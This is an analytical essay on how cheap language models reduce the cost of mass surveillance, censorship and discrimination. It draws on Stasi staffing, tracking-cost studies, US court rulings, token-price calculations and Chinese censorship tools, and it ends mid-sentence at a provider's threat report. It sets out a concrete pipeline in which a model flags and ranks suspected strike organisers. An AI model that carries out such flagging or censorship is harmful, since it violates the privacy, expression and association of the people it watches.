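# How cheap AI changes the cost of surveillance, discrimination and repression

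## What has made surveillance and repression expensive

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence or control them. Repression is the use of threats, obstruction or punishment against people for their beliefs, speech or political activity. Discrimination is worse treatment of people because of a trait such as race, religion or sex. Somebody has to follow people, read their letters, find out who wrote an anonymous pamphlet, keep the files, decide who gets a job or a passport, and make the arrests. For most of history, people did nearly all of this work, and the cost of employing them limited how many others a government, a company or a private person could watch, repress or discriminate against. AI systems that read and write text can now do part of it.

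### The rights at stake

The standard legal statement of these rights is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined. Article 17 protects everyone from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 19 covers the right to hold opinions and freedom of expression, which includes seeking, receiving and sharing information. Article 21 covers peaceful assembly, and Article 22 covers freedom of association, including the right to join a trade union. Article 26 entitles everyone to equal protection of the law and requires the law to prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, language, religion, political opinion and national origin.

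The treaty allows some surveillance, such as a police wiretap under a proper warrant. Governments may also restrict expression, assembly and association by law where this is necessary for national security, public order or a few other listed purposes. They violate the treaty when they act without legal authority or when a restriction goes further than its purpose requires. The treaty binds states, but Articles 17 and 26 also require them to protect people by law against interference and discrimination. The subject therefore includes employers who read their staff's private messages and landlords who turn away applicants of one religion, as well as secret police.

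### Models, agents and tokens

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Current models can read, classify, translate, summarise, write and program on instruction. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a database, a messaging account or a place to run code, to carry out a task of many steps on its own. If a user asks for everything public about a named person, a model without tools can use only what it learned in training, while an agent can run searches, follow links and compile a file on that person.

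Models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and companies usually charge by the token. A 300-word email is about 400 tokens, so a million such emails are about 400 million tokens. Anyone who knows the current price per token, which has been falling fast, can calculate in advance the cost of having a model read them all.

A closed-weight model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The company that runs it, the provider, can log what they ask, close their accounts, and train the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. The developer then sees none of the requests, and whoever runs the model can train it further (fine-tuning) to add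 skills or remove refusals.

### A secret police made of people

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, gives an idea of how many people it took to watch a whole population by hand. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 full-time employees and up to twice as many informants, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the number of informants that year at about 189,000, above an earlier estimate of 174,000. The country had 16 million inhabitants, so there was about one full-time employee for every 160 people and one informant for every 85. Counting both, roughly one person in 55 worked for the Stasi in some capacity.

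The ministry could watch more people only by recruiting more informers and staff. In the region of Frankfurt an der Oder, it had 533 informers in 1952 and 4,977 in 1985. By Müller-Enbergs's count, some 620,000 people worked undercover for the ministry over the life of the state, about 12,000 of them West Germans. Even at the end, it had one employee for every 160 people, and those employees included guards and technicians. The ministry could not watch everyone constantly, so officers had to choose whom to watch closely.

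East Germany repressed people despite the expense. A government that wants control badly enough will pay for it, but the price determines how many people it can watch closely and what else it must give up. East Germany's informers gathered information, but they also restrained people whom no officer had ever looked at, because East Germans could assume that colleagues, acquaintances and even relatives were reporting on them. Economists have since used the uneven spread of informers to estimate the damage. A machine that reads letters replaces the officer who read them, but it is less obvious that it replaces the informers.

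### What it costs to follow one person

The clearest hourly figures come from *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), which estimates what US federal agents would spend to track one suspect continuously by different methods. An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and worked about 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. A lone agent on foot is easy to notice and easy to lose, so covert pursuit requires a team whose members surround the suspect and take turns following. A team of five costs $250 an hour.

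A radio beeper on the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle, but they have to stay on duty for as long as the tracking lasts. A GPS device requires two agents only for an hour to fit it and another hour to remove it, and a tracking company charges about $40 a month for the signal. To track a phone, police paid the phone company, and rates varied considerably between carriers.

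| Method | Agents needed during tracking | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert team in cars | 5 | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert team on foot | 5 | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Beeper and one car | 2 | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | 0 | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | 0 | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
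| Phone, through AT&T | 0 | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone, through Sprint | 0 | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from no longer needing agents to follow the target. The beeper and the GPS device are both small transmitters on a car, but over four weeks the beeper costs almost 300 times as much because agents still have to follow it. A month of covert pursuit on foot cost 5,600 times as much as a month of phone tracking at Sprint's rate.

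Bankston and Soltani acknowledge that these calculations are rough. They left out the cost of buying equipment, reasoning that police spread it over many cases, and the cost of reviewing and using the information afterwards. The second omission matters more here because four weeks of GPS data is a long list of positions and times, and in 2014 an investigator still had to work out what the stops meant.

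### Expense as a legal protection

Most people rely on the difficulty and expense of surveillance without thinking about it. Anyone in the street can see a woman walk into a clinic, and anyone can read her divorce papers in the county archive, but hardly anybody would take the trouble to put the two together. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity", a phrase from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision about criminal records. It applies when information about a person is available but too difficult or expensive to find or read. The legal scholar Harry Surden, on whose work Bankston and Soltani build, writes of "structural privacy rights", which exist where physical and technical obstacles make some conduct so difficult or expensive that they work like a regulation. Because these rights depend on obstacles and not on legislation, a new device can remove them without any change in the law.

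Judges took up the idea in *United States v. Jones* (2012). FBI agents had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices found that this was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally requires a warrant. The majority relied on the physical trespass against the car, reasoning that would not have covered tracking by phone. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion joined by three other justices, relied on cost. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified. He joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent would have been a very tiny constable hiding in a coach,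 which gave Bankston and Soltani's paper its title. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with him about long-term tracking, so five justices held that view.

Alito gave no figures, and on timing he said only that four weeks was too long. Bankston and Soltani proposed a numerical rule, under which using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less. The rule fits the decided cases fairly well. In 1983 the Court allowed police to follow a car with a beeper, which costs more than a third as much as a covert team in cars, while GPS tracking costs well under a tenth as much. They concede that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

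A deeper objection, which the Court itself had raised in the 1983 beeper case, is that policing is not unconstitutional merely because it is efficient. High costs shielded robbers as well as dissidents, and a rule that penalises every large saving would deliberately keep police slow. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome better policing and object only to a sudden, very large gain in police power with no new legal check. Their answer seems right but incomplete, because it leaves open the harder question of which uses of surveillance the high costs usefully prevented.

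A majority of the Court adopted Alito's reasoning six years later. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) considered phone company records showing where a robbery suspect's phone had been over 127 days. The Court repeated Alito's point that long pursuit used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient". It was also concerned that carriers kept such records for up to five years, on all of the roughly 400 million devices in the country. Police could therefore retrace the movements of someone whom nobody had suspected at the time, which agents following people on foot cannot do. The Court held that obtaining even seven days of these records was a search, although a private company had made them for its own purposes.

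Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. This method starts from a place rather than a suspect. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that officers conducted a search when they acquired the defendant's location data. Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the ruling does not forbid the practice.

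Decisions like these restore some of the effort that surveillance used to require, since a warrant takes an officer's time and needs a magistrate's consent. But they restrain only American public authorities. Surveillance has also become cheaper for private employers, stalkers and foreign intelligence services, and the Fourth Amendment does not apply to them.

### The same argument about reading

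Computers could sort locations and phone numbers long before they could make much sense of a conversation. Most of the work of monitoring speech and writing was the human labour that Bankston and Soltani left out of their calculations. In *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind observed that mass surveillance had once required millions of human analysts. They thought it conceivable that language models would make surveillance, including censorship, cheaper and more effective. Their shorter 2022 taxonomy classed this as a risk they anticipated rather than one that researchers had already observed.

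When ChatGPT was new, Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked it to rate how suspicious each remark in a list was on a scale from 1 to 10. It did so, with some caveats. He then had it rate published letters to the editor by how favourable they were to Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets in 2013, and found the ratings quite accurate. The trial was tiny and informal, but a keyword search could not have done either task.

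He argued that human reviewers are expensive and easily distracted or bored, especially when searching masses of ordinary talk for something rare. If a model does the reading, those who already monitor people will read more, and organisations that never did may start. A company that searches its employees' posts for anything that could damage its reputation might also look for people who are thinking of leaving, because the extra search costs so little.

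Stanley doubted that a model that understands context would raise fewer false alarms than a keyword scanner. Such a model will pass over many innocent uses of an alarming word, but it may also flag a conversation that mentions both "fertilizer" and "truck", which a keyword scanner would ignore. He acknowledged that people are not much better. In 2012, US officials locked up a British tourist for 12 hours and refused him entry over a tweet in which "destroy" was slang for partying. Even if a model errs no more often than a person, using it to check far more messages would put far more people under suspicion.

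The security expert Bruce Schneier made the best-known version of this argument in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (December 2023). He uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a microphone and reports what they said. Phones, payment cards and apps had already made it cheap to put everybody under surveillance at once. Spying stayed scarce because even a government with spyware on a phone needed someone to listen to the calls, and censorship by keyword was crude and easy to get round. Schneier argues that models that summarise and sort conversations remove this limit. An official could ask for everyone who is planning to attend a protest, or trace a chain of command by looking for people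 who pass on similar instructions. He grants that the models miss things and make mistakes, but replies that human listeners do too, and that models can be copied a million times while human listeners can't.

People usually use "surveillance" for both halves of Schneier's distinction, but the costs of the two have fallen at different times and for different reasons. Location tracking already cost only cents an hour by 2014, without any language model. Much of what people now call AI surveillance is either tracking of this older kind or image recognition. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of sustained surveillance. They examine six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They find features that enable authoritarian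 practices under both democratic and autocratic governments, such as weak oversight and the pooling of administrative data for law enforcement. However, they rely on earlier literature for their claim about cost, and plate readers and face-recognition vans are poor evidence about machines that read text.

None of the early statements about language models included a cost estimate. Weidinger and colleagues were conjecturing, Stanley had tried a few prompts, and Schneier was making a forecast. Their argument also concerns reading, while a secret police force has to pay staff to identify people, decide what to do with them and go to their homes. A fall in price will also affect buyers differently. East Germany could afford to employ readers, but a small police department, a medium-sized employer or a vengeful former partner never could, so cheap automated reading may change more for them than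 for a state that already had the staff. The questions to answer are which of these costs have fallen, by how much, and for whom.

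## Which costs fall and which remain

Suppose a government wants to punish someone for a private message that mocks the president. Its officers have to obtain the message, read it, find out who wrote it, decide what to do about it, and go and do it. The government has to make sure that those officers obey. It also risks punishing the wrong person, or seeing the story in a foreign newspaper. The cost of one violation is the sum of all these:

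cost of a violation = collecting + reading + identifying + deciding + acting + securing obedience + errors and exposure

The last term is the expected cost of a mistake or a scandal, which is the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. This may be the largest term for an employer that searches staff messages for union organisers, because a court can award damages. A dictatorship that controls the courts and the press can almost ignore it. Other terms can also be negligible. A landlord who turns away applicants of one religion already has their names and can reject them by email.

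Language models lower some of these costs much more than others. Using a model to read messages costs almost nothing, as the calculation below shows, and an agent can try to identify the person behind an anonymous account for roughly $1 to $4. Models do not remove the cost of making arrests. The cost of collecting data depends mostly on who already holds it. An employer owns its email system, and *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how US federal agencies legally buy bulk data on people's online lives. But when an app encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode them, anyone else who wants to read them still has to break into a phone or seize it.

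For a whole programme of surveillance, it helps to group the terms by what they depend on:

total cost = F + (N × p) + (M × a)

F is the fixed cost, such as software, interception equipment and legal advice, which stays the same however many people the programme watches. N is the number of people it watches, and p is the cost of collecting and reading one person's messages. M is the number of people it singles out, and a is the cost of everything officials then do about each of them. AI models reduce p the most, but they also reduce F somewhat because they write software.

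### Reading a country's messages

If each of a country's ten million adults writes 2,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, together they write 20 billion words a day, or about 27 billion tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI priced its small GPT-6 Luna model at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At the reading price, processing everything would cost about $2,700 a day, or just under $1 million a year.

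Short answers from the model add little to the cost. If the model processes one person's day at a time and returns a ten-token verdict, the verdicts cost $50 a day for the whole country. Having it write 500 tokens of reasoning about each person first adds $2,500 a day and nearly doubles the bill.

OpenAI might refuse such a customer, but the price does not depend on OpenAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released an open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, in the same month. DeepSeek itself charges $0.15 per million tokens read outside peak hours (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). At that price, reading the country's messages would cost about $1.5 million a year. Even with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, listed at $4 per million tokens in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, reading them all would cost $39 million a year.

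A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, which is one day's writing by 60 people. The country would need about 167,000 such readers, more than the Stasi's full-time staff. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost $3.3 billion a year, and more if they had weekends off. At GPT-6 Luna's price, having the model do the reading would cost about 1/3,400 as much. This comparison doesn't account for how well the model reads.

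### Why cheap reading favours watching everyone

Reading one adult's messages by hand costs about $333 a year. Reading the messages of 10,000 suspects would cost the country $3.3 million, and reading everybody's would cost a thousand times as much, so it has to choose whom to watch. With the model, reading one adult's messages costs about 10 cents a year. Reading only the suspects' messages costs $1,000, and reading everybody's costs $1 million.

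Restricting the search to suspects therefore saves slightly less than $1 million, which is the pay of 49 officers. But somebody has to draw up the list of suspects from tips, informers and earlier cases. If that work takes more than 49 officers, reading everything is cheaper. In general, if choosing n suspects costs S, watching everyone is cheaper whenever N × p is less than S + (n × p). As p falls towards zero, only S remains, so a government that considers only its budget will end up watching everyone. It will also find people no informer had mentioned.

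The same reasoning applies to places. Stanley observes that nobody wants to pay officers to watch places where almost nothing ever happens, which is why Americans do not have a policeman on every block taking notes. Machine monitoring is cheap enough to use even in empty car parks.

The calculation does not include legal risk. Where police need a warrant that names a suspect, reading everyone's messages is illegal, and exposure may cost the government more than it saves. A government that faces no such risk no longer has a financial reason to limit whose messages it reads.

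### The people who check the results

After the model has read the messages, officials still have to follow up on the people it flags. Suppose it flags 0.1% of adults each day, or 10,000 people, and an officer spends two hours on each to read the messages in context, look up the person and write a recommendation. This work takes 20,000 hours a day, which requires 2,500 officers and costs $50 million a year. Human labour again makes up 98% of the total cost, which depends far more on the share of people the model flags than on the price of tokens.

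| Adults flagged each day | Officers needed | Officers' pay per year | Model's reading per year | Officers' share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100,000) | 25,000 | $500 million | $1 million | 99.8% |
| 0.1% (10,000) | 2,500 | $50 million | $1 million | 98% |
| 0.01% (1,000) | 250 | $5 million | $1 million | 84% |
| 0.001% (100) | 25 | $0.5 million | $1 million | 34% |

The figure of 0.1% is an assumption, though a plausible one. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the finance and software writer Patrick McKenzie says that a shortage of translators used to limit intelligence agencies but no longer does. He guesses that they might send the most interesting 0.1% of messages back to a human translator to check the nuance. His figure is a share of messages, not of people, which makes a large difference. If the average message is ten words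 long, the imaginary country sends two billion a day, and 0.1% of them is two million. At a minute each, rechecking them would occupy about 4,200 translators.

A simple rule covers all such cases. If one step accounts for a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls to

(1 − s) + s/k

of what it was. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. With human readers and human checkers, the country would spend $3.38 billion a year, of which reading is 98.5%. Making the reading 3,400 times cheaper brings the total down to 1.5% of that, or $51 million. But reading is now only 2% of the bill, so even if tokens became free, the total would fall by just another 2%. The first collapse in the price of reading changes everything, and later ones hardly matter until something else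 becomes cheaper too.

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives about 4 million reports a year. McKenzie says nobody reads 99.99% of them. If each report is 1,000 words long, GPT-6 Luna could read a year's worth for about $530. But cheaper reading does not increase the number of prosecutors, and McKenzie says the federal government could manage only about 100 complex prosecutions a year when the system began.

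Cheap AI changes whom prosecutors can choose to charge. Officials who could read only a few reports had reason to look for drug traffickers and terrorists. If a model reads every report, officials who can prosecute only 100 people can pick them from everyone in the files, or start with a person they dislike and check what the files contain about him. A shortage of prosecutors still limits the number of victims, but it doesn't protect any particular critic.

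The rule also assumes that the work stays organised as before, but a government can shorten or drop the human check. If an agent assembles the file and an officer spends ten minutes on it instead of two hours, the 2,500 officers become about 210. If the system suspends accounts or cancels travel permits automatically, the government needs almost no officers. Less checking lets more errors through, since most of the people flagged in a search for something rare are likely to be innocent. Whether those errors count as a cost to the government depends on whether anybody can hold it accountable for them.

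Alternatively, cheaper searching could lead to more searching. McKenzie argues that agencies search far more when a search is as easy as finding a word in a document than when it requires the slow work of getting a warrant. According to an old article he cites from a magazine of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, ICE agents searched the financial database about a million times a year, sometimes just to find an address. More searches produce more leads, and each lead takes an officer's time, so a government could spend more on surveillance than it did before the price fell.

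### How fast the price is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

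Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of benchmark prices, estimates the fall at five- to tenfold a year and cites earlier work with estimates from threefold to a thousandfold.

Much of the variation depends on which ability is being priced and how long AI has had it. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year when AI has just reached a level of performance, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The slower rate is probably the better guide to the price of reading, because judging the tone of a message is an old ability that Stanley could try out on an early version of ChatGPT. At that rate, the country's $1 million bill would fall to about $200,000 after a year. The faster rates apply to newer abilities, such as an agent's searching many sources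 to compile a file on someone, which affect the costs that still make up most of the bill.

Buyers can also spend the same amount on a better model instead of saving money. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), OpenAI cut Luna's price for reading from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens and reported that the new version matched the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. A security service that keeps its budget constant gets a better model each year, which may raise fewer false alarms for officers to check.

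There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. None of the five benchmarks resembles reading a stranger's messages, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. In a comment under their article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall is real, given that investors are covering AI companies' losses. Another commenter argued that the price of finished work, which includes retries, checks and human approval, must fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, which is another case of the bottleneck rule. List prices also sometimes rise. Google announced that its charge for Gemini 4 Argon would double on 1 December 2026, after a promotion. But a doubling is small beside a 3,400-fold advantage over human readers, and the argument does not need the trend to continue, because reading is already so cheap that its price no longer determines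 whether a government can do it.

### Sound and video

Analyzing speech costs little more than analyzing text. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute comes to 12,000 tokens, which GPT-6 Luna reads for about a tenth of a cent, so most of the expense is transcription. McKenzie reports that a journalist had every episode of Hillary Clinton's podcast transcribed for less than a dollar. He points out that companies used to prepare their executives carefully for television but let them talk freely on podcasts, because they reasonably assumed nobody would search through a long episode for a remark. Anyone can now do that, even years later.

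Video is far more expensive because there is so much of it. In March 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost for the United States in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed 100 million surveillance cameras and a model that processes one frame from each every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera then produces 8,640 frames and 8.64 million tokens a day, which cost 86 cents, or $315 a year. The national total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. Assigning one guard to each camera in three shifts would take 300 million guards, close to the country's population.

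The number of cameras is uncertain. A 2026 court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got* cited a count of about 70 million in 2018, which would lower the cost to $22 billion. The choice of one frame every ten seconds matters more. In ten seconds, a person can walk past a camera or hand over a package without appearing in any frame. One frame a second would cost ten times as much. But much older and simpler software can detect when nothing in a picture has moved, and skipping those frames would save a great deal on a quiet street.

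Patel expects the price to fall tenfold a year, to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. Prices since then partly support his forecast. DeepSeek's model accepts images, but DeepSeek charges more for it than the ten cents Patel assumed. Anyone may download and run the model, so other companies compete to offer it. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, listed 31 of them in October. The cheapest charged $0.018 per million tokens read, which would reduce Patel's total to about $5.7 billion, though that company's price may not hold for an order of that size.

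Patel's figure covers only the model's reading of the footage. It leaves out the model's written output and the cost of getting the footage, most of which is stored on the recorders of shops, landlords and homeowners. Collecting footage can easily cost more than having a model read it. The first customers of Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate cameras, paid $2,000 to $3,000 a year per camera, according to *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, a profile by a16z, one of the company's investors. That is six to ten times Patel's figure.

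A model also makes footage easier to use. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) singles out the ability to ask questions about video in ordinary language. To find everyone who carried a placard into a particular square, a detective no longer has to watch a week of recordings or have a programmer train a detector for each new object.

For decades, intelligence agencies have collected more than they can read. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the Snowden documents, recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse what it collected. When it had to justify the programme to Congress after spending billions of dollars, it could point only to an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. In an interview reposted by the blog New Savanna (2026), a guest of the journalist Ezra Klein recalled that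 an agency, he had forgotten which, estimated it would need eight million analysts to process a year's data. If those analysts did nothing but read text at the speed assumed above, GPT-6 Luna could do the same reading for about $47 million a year. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the number of analysts comes from one man's memory and much of what agencies collect is not text.

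Ball concludes that pervasive surveillance is "now a matter of policy and budget priorities alone." That is right about reading, which requires only a small budget. But a government must still pay for police, prosecutors and prisons if it wants to act on what it reads.

### Speed and new actors

Governments will sometimes pay for speed even when they don't care about saving money. A model that reads a message in the second before delivery can block it, whereas a censor who reads a letter a week after it arrives can only punish the writer. Police who learn of a demonstration the evening before can close the square. To work this fast with human staff, a government needs enough readers on duty at all hours to handle the busiest hour. With a model, it pays a modest surcharge. Google charges $3 per million tokens read for its Gemini 4 Neon model at standard speed, $5.40 for priority service and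 $1.50 for work that can wait, so the fastest service costs 3.6 times as much as the slowest.

A model also shortens the time needed to set up a surveillance programme. The Stasi spent decades building its network of informers. A new government with access to its citizens' messages could start reading all of them as soon as its engineers had connected the data to a model. Courts, the press and voters would have less time to object. Fast reading helps a government much less when the next step is slow. If the courts have a two-year backlog, a trial will start no sooner because officers found the evidence in a second rather than a month.

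Cheap AI also makes surveillance affordable for new actors, even where the saving is tiny by the standards of a secret police force. A company with 500 employees who each write 2,000 words a day at work would need eight or nine full-time readers to follow everything they write, at about $170,000 a year. Hardly any company would pay that to find out who is talking about a union. GPT-6 Luna would read it all for about $33 over a year of 250 working days, which a manager could charge to a credit card.

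The new actor does not need a provider's permission, because he can run an open-weight model on his own computer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models. Such people mainly lack data. An employer has its staff's email, and a school has its pupils' accounts, but a stranger has only what his target has made public. A former partner who still knows a password, however, could download ten years of private messages, perhaps a million words, and have a model search them for about 13 cents.

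## Reading everyone's messages and picking out people

A model that reads a country's messages for $1 million a year is of little use to the police until it produces a list of names. Programmers turn the messages into this list by chaining a few simple steps, most of them requests to a language model.

### From messages to a list of names

Suppose a security service wants to find people who might organise a strike on the state railway. It starts with whatever it has collected, such as public posts, text messages and recorded phone calls. Speech-recognition software turns the calls into text, and a model translates whatever the officers cannot read.

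An officer then writes an instruction in ordinary language, which might tell the model to look for people who urge railway workers to stop work, even indirectly or as a joke, and to ignore passengers who only complain about late trains. A short program sends this instruction to the model with each new batch of messages. For every writer, the model fills in the same form, giving the account name, the apparent location, whether the person is an organiser or a sympathiser, the words that support this judgement, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Because the answers all have the same form, an ordinary database can store them, combine a person's scores over several weeks and sort everyone from most to least suspect. The model then writes up the top fifty as a report in the service's usual format.

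The model generates the confidence score the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the score isn't a measurement. The service doesn't know how many of the people who scored above 90 have any interest in a strike until somebody checks a sample of them.

Writing a record for each post costs more than reading the posts, provided they are sent in batches. At its September 2026 price, GPT-6 Luna reads a million posts averaging 40 tokens each for $4. The program also has to send the instruction with every request. A 1,000-token instruction adds $100 if the posts go one at a time, but only $4 if they go in batches of 25. Writing a 100-token record for each post adds another $50. A service trying to save money would first ask for a one-word answer on each post, and request full records only for the few that look promising.

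Police forces and internet companies automated some of this work long before language models. A keyword filter flags any message that contains a word on a list. A trained classifier is a smaller AI model that learns to recognise one category of message, such as threats, from thousands of examples labelled by hand.

| | Keyword filter | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer supplies | A list of words | Thousands of labelled examples | A written description |
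| How to change the target | Edit the list | Label new examples and retrain | Rewrite a sentence |
| Irony and disguised wording | Missed unless the exact word is on the list | Found if it resembles the examples | Often found from context |
| Another language | A new list | Usually new examples | Usually the same instruction |

Being able to change the target so easily has the most serious consequences for rights. An officer searching for strike organisers can rewrite one line and search instead for people who pray at a particular mosque. He doesn't need a new contract or a technician, so he leaves little evidence for a court or a journalist to find later.

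Commercial language models read some languages much better than others, and they may be worst at the languages of the people the Chinese government most wants to watch. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly for effective monitoring. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have little to gain from serving them, and the state is paying instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in all four languages, and its stated aims include monitoring online opinion. The government has to pay the large fixed cost of developing such models before it can read these languages for a few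 cents per million tokens.

### Censorship

A censor can use the same steps but delete the message instead of reporting the writer. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, gives an example from September 2025, when a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. A user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about it. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. The incident shows that software can block a private message before delivery. Law presents it as censorship by powerful AI, but another user who sent the same phrase got the same result, which a keyword filter could have produced.

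Better evidence comes from the products that Chinese technology companies sell. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, and Ryan and colleagues report that the largest companies have turned their own censorship systems into a service for smaller ones. The search company Baidu sells a tool that uses models to estimate the probability that a post breaks the rules. Depending on the estimate, the tool blocks the post, limits its spread or queues it for human review. It also keeps a running risk score for repeat offenders, so a system for deleting posts also produces a ranked list of people. Tencent, which owns WeChat, offers its own version for offices that checks group chats, internal announcements and employees' nicknames.

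In early 2025, the writer of the newsletter NetAskari found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset contained 133,000 items. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, analysed a small part of it. Each article came with the same instruction, which addressed an AI model as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and told it to choose one of 38 categories. The highest-priority categories were military matters, social developments and current political affairs. The social category covered emergencies and grievances over people's livelihoods. TechCrunch, a technology news site, found that the rules singled out political satire, including historical analogies to current leaders, which is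 hard to catch with a list of banned words.

The leaked data is good evidence that somebody in China had language models sort news by political sensitivity on a large scale, but it does not show that anyone deleted a post as a result. Journalists widely described it as the training data for a censorship model, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The instruction gives its purpose as public opinion monitoring, an industry that tracks online discussion for local governments and companies, and the 38 categories include sport and culture. When researchers at the China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, it returned a category in a format other software can read. The project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, and calls the data's exact purpose unclear.

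Chinese companies still employ people to review content. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers and found that the most common salary range was $420 to $840 a month. A reviewer who earns $630 a month and reads 250 words a minute gets through about 2.6 million words in that month. GPT-6 Luna would read the same amount for about 35 cents. Companies would have stopped hiring if they only wanted the reading done. In the advertisements, they also seek "political acumen" and a feel for what is about to become sensitive, because the party changes its limits without notice and written instructions soon go out of date. Reviewers also correct the software's mistakes, and engineers use the corrections to improve it. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to become less dependent on people.

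Law is more hopeful about dissidents' prospects. He relies on what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more people censor themselves, the fewer examples of dissent a government has to train its software on. People also invent puns and code words faster than the software learns them. The problem is most serious for trained classifiers, which need labelled examples of each kind of dissent. A general language model has already been trained on a great deal of uncensored Chinese, though Law replies that foreign posts differ too much from the slang on Chinese platforms to fill the gap. In 2022, protesters against covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which left no text to classify.

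It is unclear whether any of this has saved the Chinese government money. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. That figure covers all policing and predates modern language models, so it mainly shows how much the government was spending on other kinds of policing.

### Three operations that used Claude

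In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a threat report, which is a provider's account of misuse it has found on its own services. The chapter on surveillance covers operations that Anthropic stopped between January and July, including the three cases below and others involving Iranian units and Chinese local police.

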